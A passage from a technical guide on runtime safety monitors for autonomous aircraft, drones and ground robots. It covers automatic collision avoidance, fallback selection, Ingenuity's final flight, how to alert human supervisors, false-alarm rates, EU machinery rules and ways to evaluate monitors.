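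LeClair and colleagues do this with a risk ratio, the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, 5 happen in conditions it doesn't cover, 10 happen despite an attempted recovery, and the system itself causes 2. The ratio is 17 / 100 = 0.17. If a faulty terrain map made the system cause 90 collisions instead of 2, the ratio would be 1.05 and the fleet would be safer without the system.

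They also distinguish two kinds of false alarm. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily. In an erroneous activation, a fault such as a wrong terrain map makes it act. The proposed limits are much stricter for errors that could cause a collision.

| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
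| Nuisance activation while flying continuously at the minimum clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk while cruising | 1 in 100,000 |

How late the system should act depends on the pilot. Air Force flight testers treat a dive as routine if the pilot has more than 8 seconds to recognise an error and still recover. They call a dive high risk if the pilot has less than 2.5 seconds, and below 1.5 seconds they require a trusted automatic recovery system. For an unaware, disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the system to activate with 4 to 10 seconds left. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the crash probabilities behind the risk labels, so these times are starting points.

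### The record of saves and the pilot's override

Auto GCAS had saved four pilots by August 2016, when the F-16 student met the system's testers. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One, credits it with saving 10 pilots in nine F-16s. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the total at 13 pilots in 12 F-16s.

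These saves are stronger evidence than a rover's early stop, because an aircraft seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. However, the number of saves doesn't give a success rate. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. That claim is harder to check because doing so would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

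Armed forces are still adding Auto GCAS to more aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. The Israeli air force will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

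Auto GCAS monitors the pilot, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and takes over when a crash is imminent. The recovery starts automatically, but the pilot can override it. When the student in Arizona woke to his instructor's radio calls and began to pull up, the system had already started the recovery.

The override lets the pilot cancel an erroneous activation, but a conscious, disoriented pilot can also use it to cancel a correct one. LeClair and colleagues therefore want the warning to stay on as long as the terrain is a threat, even after the pilot disconnects the system. A pilot can usually see in daylight whether an activation is a mistake, but in cloud has to cross-check other instruments, which takes time that a low-flying aircraft may not have.

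### From fighters to small drones and light aircraft

In 2012 NASA tested a version of Auto GCAS, its automatic ground collision avoidance system, on a small research drone. The software ran as an app on an Android phone linked to the autopilot. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012), the system repeatedly commanded pull-ups or sharp turns when the drone came too close to mountainsides and ridgelines. The test showed that the method works on a cheap aircraft with modest computing power, but it did not show how often the method fails.

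NASA later adapted the software for light aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), Hook, Urban and colleagues tested it in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies with a Cessna 172, and it prevented 98.45 percent of the collisions. Many of the failures happened close to stalling speed in very mountainous terrain. Recoveries with a climbing left turn worked 96.61 percent of the time, compared with 98.78 percent for a climbing right turn. In a separate test, the software predicted left turns less accurately, so the aircraft did not always follow the path that the software had checked for terrain.

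The false-alarm test used replays of more than 8,000 real flights near Van Nuys airport in California, totalling over 3,000 hours. The software would have intervened unnecessarily at least once on 34 percent of them. That is roughly 0.9 affected flights per flight hour, nine times the loosest limit on nuisance interventions in the certification proposal. Most of these interventions came near airports, where pilots fly low on purpose, often while practising landings.

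Hook and colleagues had only the positions and speeds that the aircraft broadcast on these flights, so they estimated the bank angle and other values. At least one false activation came from an error in the recorded altitude, so the true rate of these may be lower. But most recoveries in the simulations left a comfortable gap above the terrain, which suggests that the software acts early. Acting later would reduce nuisance activations but leave a smaller gap.

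LeClair and colleagues tested a different version in 53 flights totaling 61 hours. They report few nuisance activations but also found critical deficiencies in the software. Even with no nuisance activations, 61 hours would be too few to establish a nuisance rate of 1 in 1,000 hours.

### Choosing between fallbacks

A monitor that watches for several hazards needs a rule for choosing a response when the hazards require different ones. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe NASA's tests of such a monitor on an eight-rotor drone.

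| Hazard | When the monitor acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | The number of satellites or the position accuracy reaches its failure level | Land at once |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land at once |
| Lost pilot radio link | The control signal falls below its minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle | Less than 50 feet (15 metres) away | Hover, so that the pilot can take over |
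| Loss of control over people | Combined likelihood and harm are too high | Land at once or fly to the assigned point |

For the last hazard, the software predicts where the drone would fall and estimates the chance of a casualty from the number of people there, whether they are indoors and how hard the drone would hit. If two hazards occur together, the software gives landing at once the highest priority, followed by flying to the assigned landing point and then hovering. Another program checks that the autopilot can carry out the chosen action. It permits landing at any time, but hovering only if the position and speed estimates are healthy.

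On the first 61 flights, the monitor only logged its decisions. On the next 54, it could command the autopilot, and the pilot had a switch to disconnect it. The team added virtual buildings and crowds to an empty test range, and the monitor chose the intended response to them.

Two of the monitor's decisions show the limits of a fixed order of priority. On one flight, the drone was in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings and over a dense virtual crowd. The obstacle rule required a hover, but the crowd rule required an immediate landing and took priority, so the drone began to descend. A controlled descent is less dangerous than a fall, but the drone could still land among people. On another flight, the monitor ordered an immediate landing because the battery was low. The pilot stopped the descent, flew the drone back towards its launch point and landed it there. The pilot had judged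 that the remaining charge was enough to reach a better landing place, a possibility that the monitor's battery rule left out.

The tests show that the decision logic works, but not that the responses are safe. The team did not damage the motors or the autopilot, and they set the wind used in the risk estimate to a constant in advance. The tests also did not assess how well the autopilot flew after changing mode.

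### Ingenuity's last flight

Landing immediately after losing navigation is sensible only if the aircraft can still control its speed over the ground. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost that ability on Flight 72, its last. Its software tracked surface features with a downward-looking camera to estimate the helicopter's speed and keep it slow enough to land safely. JPL had designed this system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground, but on Flight 72 the helicopter was among steep sand ripples with very little texture. Perseverance's visual odometry also failed on this kind of surface.

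On this short vertical flight, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds, about a second before tracking failed. In the most likely sequence, the hard landing snapped all four blades, and the damaged rotor shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off. Power demand then rose so high that the radio link failed.

The evidence also fits other sequences of events. The team told SpaceNews that fatigue or unseen damage from the previous flight could have made the blades break just before touchdown. The team no longer believes its early theory that the blades struck the ground.

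The best warnings of the emergency landing on Flight 71 came before the helicopter took off. On Flight 70 the navigation system's performance was starting to degrade but was still within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71 the system triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter hit the sand moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit. It bounced but showed no apparent damage. A monitor that compared the number of tracked features from one flight to the next might have raised an alarm after Flight 70, while the helicopter was still on the ground.

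By the time tracking failed on Flight 72, the helicopter had no good fallback. Hovering and flying elsewhere both require a speed estimate. Without camera tracking, the helicopter could estimate its speed only by adding up measured accelerations, and small errors accumulate quickly. For example, an acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared would produce a speed error of 1.2 metres per second in 12 seconds, more than twice the design limit of 0.5. Climbing would have widened the camera's view, but perhaps only to more bare sand, and the speed error would have kept growing.

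Staying on the ground would have been safe, but it would have ended Ingenuity's work as an aircraft, which makes a risky flight easier to justify under the cost rule. A lower hop might have been a better compromise. The helicopter descended at about 0.9 metres per second, so coming down from 4 metres would take a little over 4 seconds, and the same illustrative error would stay just under the limit. However, the hop was meant to find out where the helicopter was, and it would have seen less from 4 metres.

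The investigators recommended navigation that works over terrain with few features, which would address the probable cause. They also recommended more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong, which would help a team recognise a problem like the one on Flight 70 sooner.

### Finding somewhere to land

A drone with a working camera can look for a safe place to land. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compared this with the default emergency response for drones over cities, which is to stop the motors and open a parachute wherever the drone is.

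One drone landing system labels each part of an image taken from about 50 metres up as road, building, tree, low vegetation and so on. It rules out landing places close to roads, cars or buildings and ranks the rest. A monitor then re-examines the best candidate at full resolution. If the monitor finds something unsafe, it rejects that place and checks the next one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

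The test used 70 images with known labels, both unaltered and with simulated faults. Each landing place had a hazard score from 0 to 1, and any place that contained a road, car or building scored 1. The table shows how much the software reduced this score compared with the default parachute.

| Image | Reduction from choosing a place | Further reduction from the monitor | Safe places the monitor rejected |
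|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.5% |
| Changed brightness | 0.40 | 0.14 | 16.5% |
| Shifted pixels | 0.50 | 0.13 | 14.1% |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.10 | 20.0% |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.03 | 50.5% |

Choosing a landing site gave most of the benefit, and the monitor added less when the image was poor. With motion blur, it rejected 94 percent of unsafe sites but also half the safe ones, which left the drone with worse choices. In fog, it missed about a third of the unsafe sites.

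A stricter monitor did not always make the drone safer. One version rejected 90 percent of unsafe places in the unaltered images, up from 82 percent, but the total reduction in hazard fell from 0.65 to 0.63 because it also rejected more safe places. Another version ran the image network repeatedly to measure its uncertainty. This improved the total reduction by only 0.004 and increased the time per image from 2 seconds to about 35, which is probably too long for a drone with a failing motor.

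The image network is several years old, so its error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison with the parachute is also approximate, because the camera pointed forwards at an angle and could not see directly below the drone. Guerin and colleagues instead used the bottom centre of the image as the default landing place. They tested only the choice of landing place, not whether a damaged drone could reach it.

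### Keeping a drone inside its permitted area

Some drone flights in Europe need a permit based on a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024), SORA at the time required the operator to define the space where the drone would normally fly and a contingency space where it could manoeuvre if something went wrong. It also required the drone's position to be checked against these limits during the flight, which is what a monitor does.

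The contingency space has to be large enough for the fallback. The fixed-wing drone in the earlier example needs 91 metres to turn parallel to a boundary. If a remote pilot must first take 2.5 seconds to react, the drone travels another 50 metres, so it needs 141 metres in total. A multirotor can stop, but at 15 metres per second, with a 1-second delay and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 53 metres to do so.

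A drone that loses all power can't turn or stop. The containment monitor on NASA's test drone continuously predicts the path the drone would take if it fell, and orders an immediate landing if that path crosses the boundary. Without air resistance or wind, a drone flying horizontally at 15 metres per second and a height of 50 metres would fall for 3.2 seconds and travel 48 metres forward. From 100 metres it would travel 68 metres, so the safe distance from the boundary grows with height.

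Baumeister and colleagues used RTLola, a language for writing precise rules about streams of sensor data, to build monitors for Volocopter, a German aircraft manufacturer. Engineers write a rule once, and the software turns it into a monitor that they can test on recorded flights, in simulation, on the aircraft's hardware and in the air. Only the code connecting the monitor to each data source changes, so they don't have to validate the rule again each time.

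Their boundary monitor calculates the drone's distance from each edge of the permitted area and estimates the time until it would cross one. Time is a better basis for an alarm than distance because it accounts for the drone's speed and direction. A drone 60 metres from the boundary may be flying parallel to it or 3 seconds from crossing it. The fixed-wing drone with a remote pilot would need an alarm at least about 7 seconds (141 / 20) before the crossing.

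In the final test flight, on a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station. The test showed that the monitor could run during a real flight, but Baumeister and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. The monitor only notified the pilot, although they suggest that later versions could trigger a response automatically. An automatic response would matter most when the radio link fails, because a monitor in the ground station then stops receiving the drone's position, and the pilot can no longer act on its last warning.

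## Calling the human in time and with enough information

A monitor that only notifies a person, like the one on Volocopter's cargo drone, prevents harm only if that person notices the alert, understands it and can still act. How long the person's response takes depends on the supervisor's role.

| Role | What the supervisor does | If nobody answers | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve beforehand | Accepts or rejects an action before it starts | The action does not happen | As long as the vehicle can wait safely |
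| Veto | Cancels an action that the software has announced | The action goes ahead | Seconds, set by the length of the veto window |
| Take over | Controls the vehicle directly | The fallback runs | Seconds to react, then often minutes of driving |
| Decide after a stop | Chooses the next move for a stationary vehicle | The vehicle stays where it is | Minutes, or a day or more on Mars |

Supervisors can be busy or out of contact, so engineers must choose what the robot does when nobody answers. If a message is lost, a robot that needs approval to stop could drive into a ditch, while one that stops unless someone vetoes it would stay parked. For a risky action, such as crossing a doubtful slope, it is safer to require approval beforehand, because the robot then stays off the slope if nobody replies.

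*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which one person directed several simulated vehicles searching for targets. People did better when the software waited for their consent than when it acted unless they objected. That supports asking a human for approval when a decision can wait, but not when a vehicle has to brake in front of a drop-off.

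### How long people need

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such studies, reports mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A robot moving at 4 metres per second travels 79 metres in the longest of these times. The average is a poor basis for a safety limit because many people take longer. Remote supervisors may also take longer than drivers, because they can't feel the vehicle move and may be watching another one.

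Porat and colleagues tested something closer to a monitor's alert. Five experienced operators of military drones each supervised five simulated aircraft by comparing 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took 5 minutes, and finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes on average. A later version displayed all the aircraft at once and marked each reading as normal, warning or fault. With this display, operators noticed a fault after about 5 seconds on average, even with ten aircraft, but were no quicker at finding its cause. The same five people tested each version, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

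A warning colour can get the supervisor's attention in seconds and still not tell them what to do. In an invented example, an alert takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, the supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice it and 10 to choose a response, and the command takes 0.5 seconds to return, for a total of 16 seconds. Any hazard that gives less warning than that needs an automatic response. At 4 metres per second, the alarm would have to come 64 metres before the last point where the robot can brake in time. In Kang and Seo's field tests, fewer than half of the events had an alarm more than 2 seconds before the person took over.

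A fatal road crash in March 2018 shows the danger of having neither an automatic response nor an alert. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes how an Uber test car detected a woman six seconds before hitting her but kept changing its classification of her. It identified the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had not enabled emergency braking in that situation, and the system was not designed to alert the driver. An alert 1.3 seconds before impact would probably have been too late for the driver to react, but one at six seconds might have been early enough.

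A takeover can also create new danger. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found that safety drivers had to intervene significantly more often when the remote driver had less than 200 kilometres of experience. Harsh braking was one of the most frequent problems. In the cost rule, such mistakes raise *r*, the chance that the intervention causes the loss. A supervisor who rarely drives the robot may do better to choose a stop or route that the software can carry out.

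### When most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor detects 60 percent of hazards, about the same share as Kang and Seo's alarm, and raises ten false alarms an hour. If the robot meets one real hazard an hour, the share of alarms that are real is

0.6 / (0.6 + 10) = 0.057, or about 6 percent

Detecting every hazard would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9 percent, because the ten false alarms an hour would remain. Four such robots would produce 40 false alarms an hour, or one every 90 seconds, along with 2.4 real ones. The next table shows how the share changes if detection stays at 60 percent.

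| False alarms per robot per hour | One real hazard per hour | One real hazard per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 percent real | 0.6 percent real |
| 1 | 38 percent real | 6 percent real |
| 0.1 | 86 percent real | 38 percent real |

In practice, a threshold strict enough to cut false alarms tenfold would usually make the monitor miss more hazards too. The table also shows that when a monitor tested on hazardous ground is used on easy ground, a larger share of its alarms will be false because real hazards are rarer, even if the software performs just as well.

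People tend to respond less to alarms that are often false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 students did a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Probability matching means responding to about the share of alarms that one expects to be true. If a supervisor did this when only 6 percent of alarms were real, and could not tell which, they would respond to about 3 percent of hazards, even though the monitor detects 60 percent. This estimate extrapolates far below the alarm reliabilities tested in the experiment.

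False alerts and misses affect attention differently. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked where four groups of people looked while flying a simulated drone and searching the ground. One group had no automatic check of the drone's systems, and another had a check that was always right. The other two had checks that were 60 percent reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. People with frequent false alerts were slower to turn to the system readings after an alert, while those with frequent misses spent less time looking at the ground.

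The size of the effect is less certain. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored warnings at both high and low reliability. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied to a similar degree despite different false-alarm rates. But a driver can check a warning by looking at the road, whereas a remote supervisor may have only the robot's images.

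Even a supervisor who trusts every alarm has limited time to check them. If each takes 30 seconds, the 42 alarms an hour from four robots take up 21 minutes. If they arrive at random, about one in three will come while the supervisor is still checking another. Dust or rain could also set off alarms on several robots at once.

### Alert levels and the number of robots

Most alarms should therefore produce an automatic response without calling anyone. One possible arrangement for a ground robot has three levels.

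| Level | Automatic response | What reaches the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Slow down and take more readings | A silent mark on the map |
| Warning | Stop at the last suitable place | A call to choose the next move |
| Emergency | Brake or start the escape manoeuvre at once | A report, and a call if the robot needs help |

Suppose that slowing down and taking another look clears 90 percent of the false alarms but keeps 95 percent of the real ones. Each robot then makes 1 false call and 0.57 real calls an hour, so about 36 percent of calls are real. Four robots together make about six calls an hour instead of 42. If each slowdown takes 10 seconds, the ten false alarms delay a robot by less than two minutes an hour. These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on the second look providing new information, which ten more images of the same misleading shadow may not do.

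Abraham and colleagues propose, but had not yet tested, a similar filter for rescue drones, with separate states for confident, uncertain and unreliable vision. If several drones need help at once, the software ranks their requests, and those waiting continue on their own best estimates until the operator is free. That may be reasonable for a drone that has possibly found a missing person, but a vehicle waiting for help with a hazard should run its fallback.

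Studies disagree about how many vehicles one person can supervise. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) puts earlier estimates at two to 12. Its own experiment tested only monitoring. The 24 participants each watched three to nine simulated cars and passed any that needed help to a separate operator. They did best with five to seven cars and could handle nine for short periods. They often stepped in unnecessarily when they had only three.

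In that experiment, each car made a stop that might require help about once every 10 minutes, so seven cars produced about 42 such stops an hour, roughly the same rate as the four robots' alarms. But each trial lasted only 15 minutes, and the participants never had to rescue a car. Porat and colleagues found a similar difference between watching and controlling drones, with an experienced operator able to supervise up to 15 but control the missions and cameras of only three.

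A team can estimate how many robots one supervisor can handle by dividing the time the supervisor can spend on alarms by the time each robot requires. If the supervisor can spend half of each hour on alarms, and each robot produces 10.6 alarms an hour that take 30 seconds each, the limit is 1,800 / (10.6 × 30) = 5.7, or five robots. This estimate does not hold during a long takeover. While driving one robot for 10 minutes, the supervisor would miss about five alarms from three others. Either a second person must handle those alarms, or the other robots must be able to stop and wait safely.

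### What an alert should contain

An alert should identify the hazard, show the evidence, give the time left, state which fallback has started and list the remaining choices. An alert for the robot approaching a bank might read:

*Robot 3: side slope rising from 12 to 19 degrees in the next 6 metres. Height map and camera agree. Slowing now; will stop in 8 seconds on level ground. Choose: stop and wait, back out 10 metres, or take control. No answer: stop and wait.*

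The alarm should say what the robot is already doing about the hazard, because a supervisor may otherwise rush to do the same thing. It should also include a picture with the planned path and the suspect ground marked. People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them against other information, and a picture also helps them dismiss false alarms faster.

The experiment with the 24 participants also tested the value of explanations. The follow-up, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), reports that each car's display included a timer showing how long it had been stationary and a message giving the reason. Participants arranged help 92 percent of the time when the message requested it, and left the car alone 94 percent of the time when it did not. Many said they valued the timer and the stated reason.

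The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when the display gave no sign of progress. A robot waiting for a better satellite fix should therefore update its message, for example by showing how many satellites it has found.

In Bogg and Birrell's study, the border of a car's video normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for 10 seconds. Without this change, people intervened more often, both when a car needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border reassured people that the software had registered the stop. This reassurance prevents needless interventions, but it could delay help if the software is wrong. When the monitor is uncertain, its message should not imply that everything is normal.

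Short alerts can also lose the information that makes them useful. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) presents a prototype that uses a language model to advise drone supervisors on safety, ethics and regulations. In one example, the wind is 22 miles per hour and getting worse, and the advice is to fly lower and slower. The final summary mentions strong gusts and a need to adjust the flight, but leaves out the wind speed and both adjustments. A fixed template filled in by the monitor would be less fluent but keep the facts the supervisor needs.

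### Judging terrain through a remote camera

A supervisor and a robot can reach different conclusions about the same ground because they have different information. Feng and colleagues note that a robot may detect the start of a slip from vibration that its operator never sees. The operator may recognise a bush that the robot can push through, while the software treats it as a solid obstacle. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how closely their thresholds match:

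alignment = 1 − |human threshold − robot threshold| / range

On a risk scale from 0 to 1, a person who rejects paths above 0.5 and a robot that rejects them above 0.7 have an alignment of 0.8. The measure can reveal likely disagreements before a mission, but it doesn't show who is right.

Asking an operator for approval adds little protection when the operator has only the robot's camera feed, which can't show a ditch behind a crest. The robot should try another viewpoint before requesting a decision, and the alert should mark ground that no sensor has covered. Switching between the map and the camera also divides the operator's attention, so the alert should link the suspect patch on the map to the same patch in the camera view.

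Delay also makes the picture misleading. If video takes half a second to arrive, a robot moving at 4 metres per second is already 2 metres beyond the position on the screen, and it moves farther before the supervisor's command arrives. A command to continue may arrive after the ground ahead has changed, so it should apply only to a specified stretch of the path and expire after a set time.

On a slow link, engineers must also choose what to send. Feng and colleagues explain that a simple map of passable and impassable ground needs little bandwidth but doesn't show how risky each patch is. A detailed map shows the risk but can overwhelm the operator. For an urgent alert, a small image of the suspect patch and a few numbers may be more useful than a full video stream. The display should also show the age of the latest image, because the operator could otherwise mistake a frozen picture from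 a moving robot for a live picture from a parked one.

### Two interventions underground

The 2021 final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge shows what a person can add to autonomous robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes the run by Team MARBLE, which finished third. Its four robots, two with legs and two with wheels, worked with one supervisor and found 18 of the 40 objects in the 60 minutes allowed.

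In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman describe a 60-minute run in which the supervisor took control of two legged robots, one after the other. Three minutes into the run, the supervisor spent 4 minutes steering the first into a narrow cave passage. They explain that the autonomous system had not chosen this route because the robot was more likely to get into difficulty there. At 22 minutes, the supervisor drove the second robot through fog for 10 minutes, expecting a large unexplored area beyond. The two interventions took 14 minutes in total, considerably increased the area explored and led to eight of the 18 finds.

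The supervisor took over both times without an alarm, after seeing a possible gain that the software couldn't weigh against the risk. Nobody knows how much the robots would have found without these interventions, and a robot stuck in the cave at minute 3 would have lost nearly its whole mission. The gamble was reasonable in a competition, where the supervisor was risking a robot's remaining search time and not a life.

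The other three takeovers achieved little. In one, the supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to drive a robot down some stairs but failed because the radio link kept dropping. In the other two, which were short, the supervisor turned robots away from the course exit as a precaution, although the planner was set up to avoid it. The five takeovers took the supervisor 18 minutes in total.

The robots' cameras sent 21 automatic reports of possible objects, and 11 were correct, a far better ratio than 6 percent. The attached images helped the supervisor sort the reports quickly. The supervisor still missed three objects for which information had arrived, because of the workload, even though the team had limited itself to four robots so that one person could follow them all.

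### Asking every time or delegating within bounds

Some engineers would have the robot ask a person whenever risk crosses a threshold. The person may know something the software doesn't, as MARBLE's supervisor did, and remains clearly responsible for the decision. Fixed limits also don't work in every situation. A limit that suits dry rock may be dangerous after rain, and a robot that stays within it won't call anyone.

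The opposing view is that people should set the limits beforehand and let the vehicle act within them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues for this in military robotics, comparing it to a commander who states the purpose and the acceptable risk, then leaves subordinates to carry out the task. It argues that the usual idea of human control assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. It also acknowledges that several principles of this style of command apply to machines only in some contexts. A human subordinate, for example, may realise that an order no longer serves its purpose.

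*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the team's supervisor shifted from directing where and how each robot moved to assigning tasks that the robots carried out themselves. The win shows that one person could direct a capable team of robots without approving each movement, but it doesn't prove that delegation caused the win, since the competing teams also had different robots and software.

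Supervisors can also specify in advance which conditions should trigger an alert. In *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (2019), the supervisor writes these conditions in a formal language, and the software simulates how the mission may unfold to estimate whether they will occur. For example, a supervisor could request an alert if the chance of a robot returning with less than 20 percent charge exceeds one in ten. This gives more warning than waiting for the battery to reach 20 percent, provided the simulation is realistic.

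The better default is to let the robot take actions that reduce risk on its own. It should never need permission to slow down or stop, because asking uses up lead time and people can't reliably answer 42 alarms an hour. It should, however, ask before exceeding a limit the team has set. If the team has authorised slopes up to 15 degrees, a robot facing an 18-degree slope should stop short of it, request approval, and treat silence as a refusal. No approval should override a hard limit that protects people.

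As the cave passage shows, one weakness of this arrangement is that cautious limits can hide opportunities. Without needing to raise an alarm, robots could list the routes they have rejected, with the reason and estimated gain for each, for the supervisor to review when there is time.

### The EU's supervisory function

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will make some of these design choices legal requirements. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). Its annex on safety requirements covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors, and requires a supervisory function where relevant.

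This function must let a supervisor remotely receive information from the machine that gives a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention, including impending ones, so an alert sent only after the wheels have sunk would be hard to defend. The regulation does not set a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum lead time.

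A supervisor may use the supervisory function only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices must be working. The function therefore doesn't cover the kind of remote driving that took MARBLE's robot into the cave.

The machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Designers who rely on a radio link will need to decide how this rule applies when the link fails. Read strictly, it may require a robot that loses contact to stop where it is instead of driving back to where it last had a signal, so its route would have to avoid places where stopping is dangerous.

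## Testing a monitor before relying on it

A team can test a monitor in five steps. It first settles the list of hazards and defines what counts as an event. It then replays recorded drives through the monitor, runs the monitor in the field without letting it intervene, injects faults, and finally allows it to intervene. The easiest and safest steps come first so that the team can reject a useless monitor before it controls a vehicle.

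### Deciding what counts as an event

The team should write down its definitions before it sees any results, because the same drive can give very different counts under different definitions. Suppose a person takes over from a robot four times, first when it has made a wrong turn and would have to double back, then twice when it has wandered around one spot for more than a minute, and finally when it is about to hit a tree.

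Kang and Seo count only takeovers prompted by a hazard to the robot, so they would record one event. Shah, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *WildOS*, count an intervention when a robot has made no progress towards its goal for 60 seconds and has stayed within a 10-metre radius. They would record two interventions and treat the takeover at the tree as a failed run. The safety operator in *TravSUITE* intervenes for an imminent collision or a lack of progress, so *TravSUITE* would record three. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) counts a robot that is about to hit lethal terrain or has committed to a route that would force it to double back, but not one that wanders. It would record two, the wrong turn and the takeover at the tree, neither of which *WildOS* would record as an intervention.

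The choice of which interventions to count can decide which system looks better. In a test with a blocked trail, Shah and colleagues' robot needed no interventions in three runs, while a competing system needed one in each. The competing system kept returning to the blocked trail, but it was not in danger. If only takeovers before a hazard had counted, both systems would have scored zero.

Recording the cause of each takeover lets readers decide for themselves which ones count. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) does this for a long drive with eight takeovers. Five happened because wet ground gave too little grip, two because the sensors could not detect small trees, and one because the planner cut the corners of a tight passage. The paper classes only the tree and planner takeovers as safety-related, but a team testing a slip monitor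 would care most about the five on wet ground.

The definition must also state when a failure starts and ends. *FailPoint-X* (2026), which collects failures and takeovers for training robots, marks the start as an interval from the first frame at which the failure may have begun to a frame by which it has certainly happened. A team can calculate the detection rate from each end of such an interval to see whether the result changes. One person made all the annotations for *FailPoint-X*, so it is unknown how far a second reviewer would have agreed.

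### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Events with an alarm in time, divided by all events | False alarms |
| False alarms per hour | Alarms during safe driving, divided by hours of safe driving | Misses |
| Lead time | Last moment at which an intervention would work, minus the time of the alarm | Whether anyone or anything responds |
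| Harm prevented | Losses without the monitor, minus losses with it | The cost of preventing them |
| Mission time lost | Mission time with the monitor, minus mission time without it | Safety |

The last two measures require comparing the same vehicle with and without the monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three quantities for this comparison. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the mission performance lost. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor, so a report that gives only the gain doesn't show how much hazard remains.

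Time lost should include the minutes a person spends correcting the vehicle. The total can be substantial even when the number of takeovers falls. On a 1,277-metre off-road route, the navigation system in *PIVOT* (2026) needed less human help than a system that used only the shape of the ground, but took 20.1 minutes longer. *PIVOT* counts each continuous takeover as one intervention, so readers can't tell a ten-second correction from a ten-minute rescue unless the team reports how long each lasted.

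### Why accuracy per image says little

Replaying logs is the quickest way to compare monitors, but the score it produces, the share of images that the monitor classifies correctly, can be misleading. Guerin and colleagues show this by simulating a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image fault. The monitor stops the car if the camera image loses contrast or the detected objects jump about implausibly.

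The monitor caught about three-quarters of the perception errors when each image was scored separately, and reduced availability by only 0.065. When scored by what happened to the car, it prevented half the accidents but cut availability by 80 percent. One alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a single false alarm could reduce availability by far more than one image. If a monitor wrongly rejected 1 percent of safe images, independently of one another, it would stop 1 − 0.99²²⁰, or 89 percent, of safe runs, since each run had 220 images.

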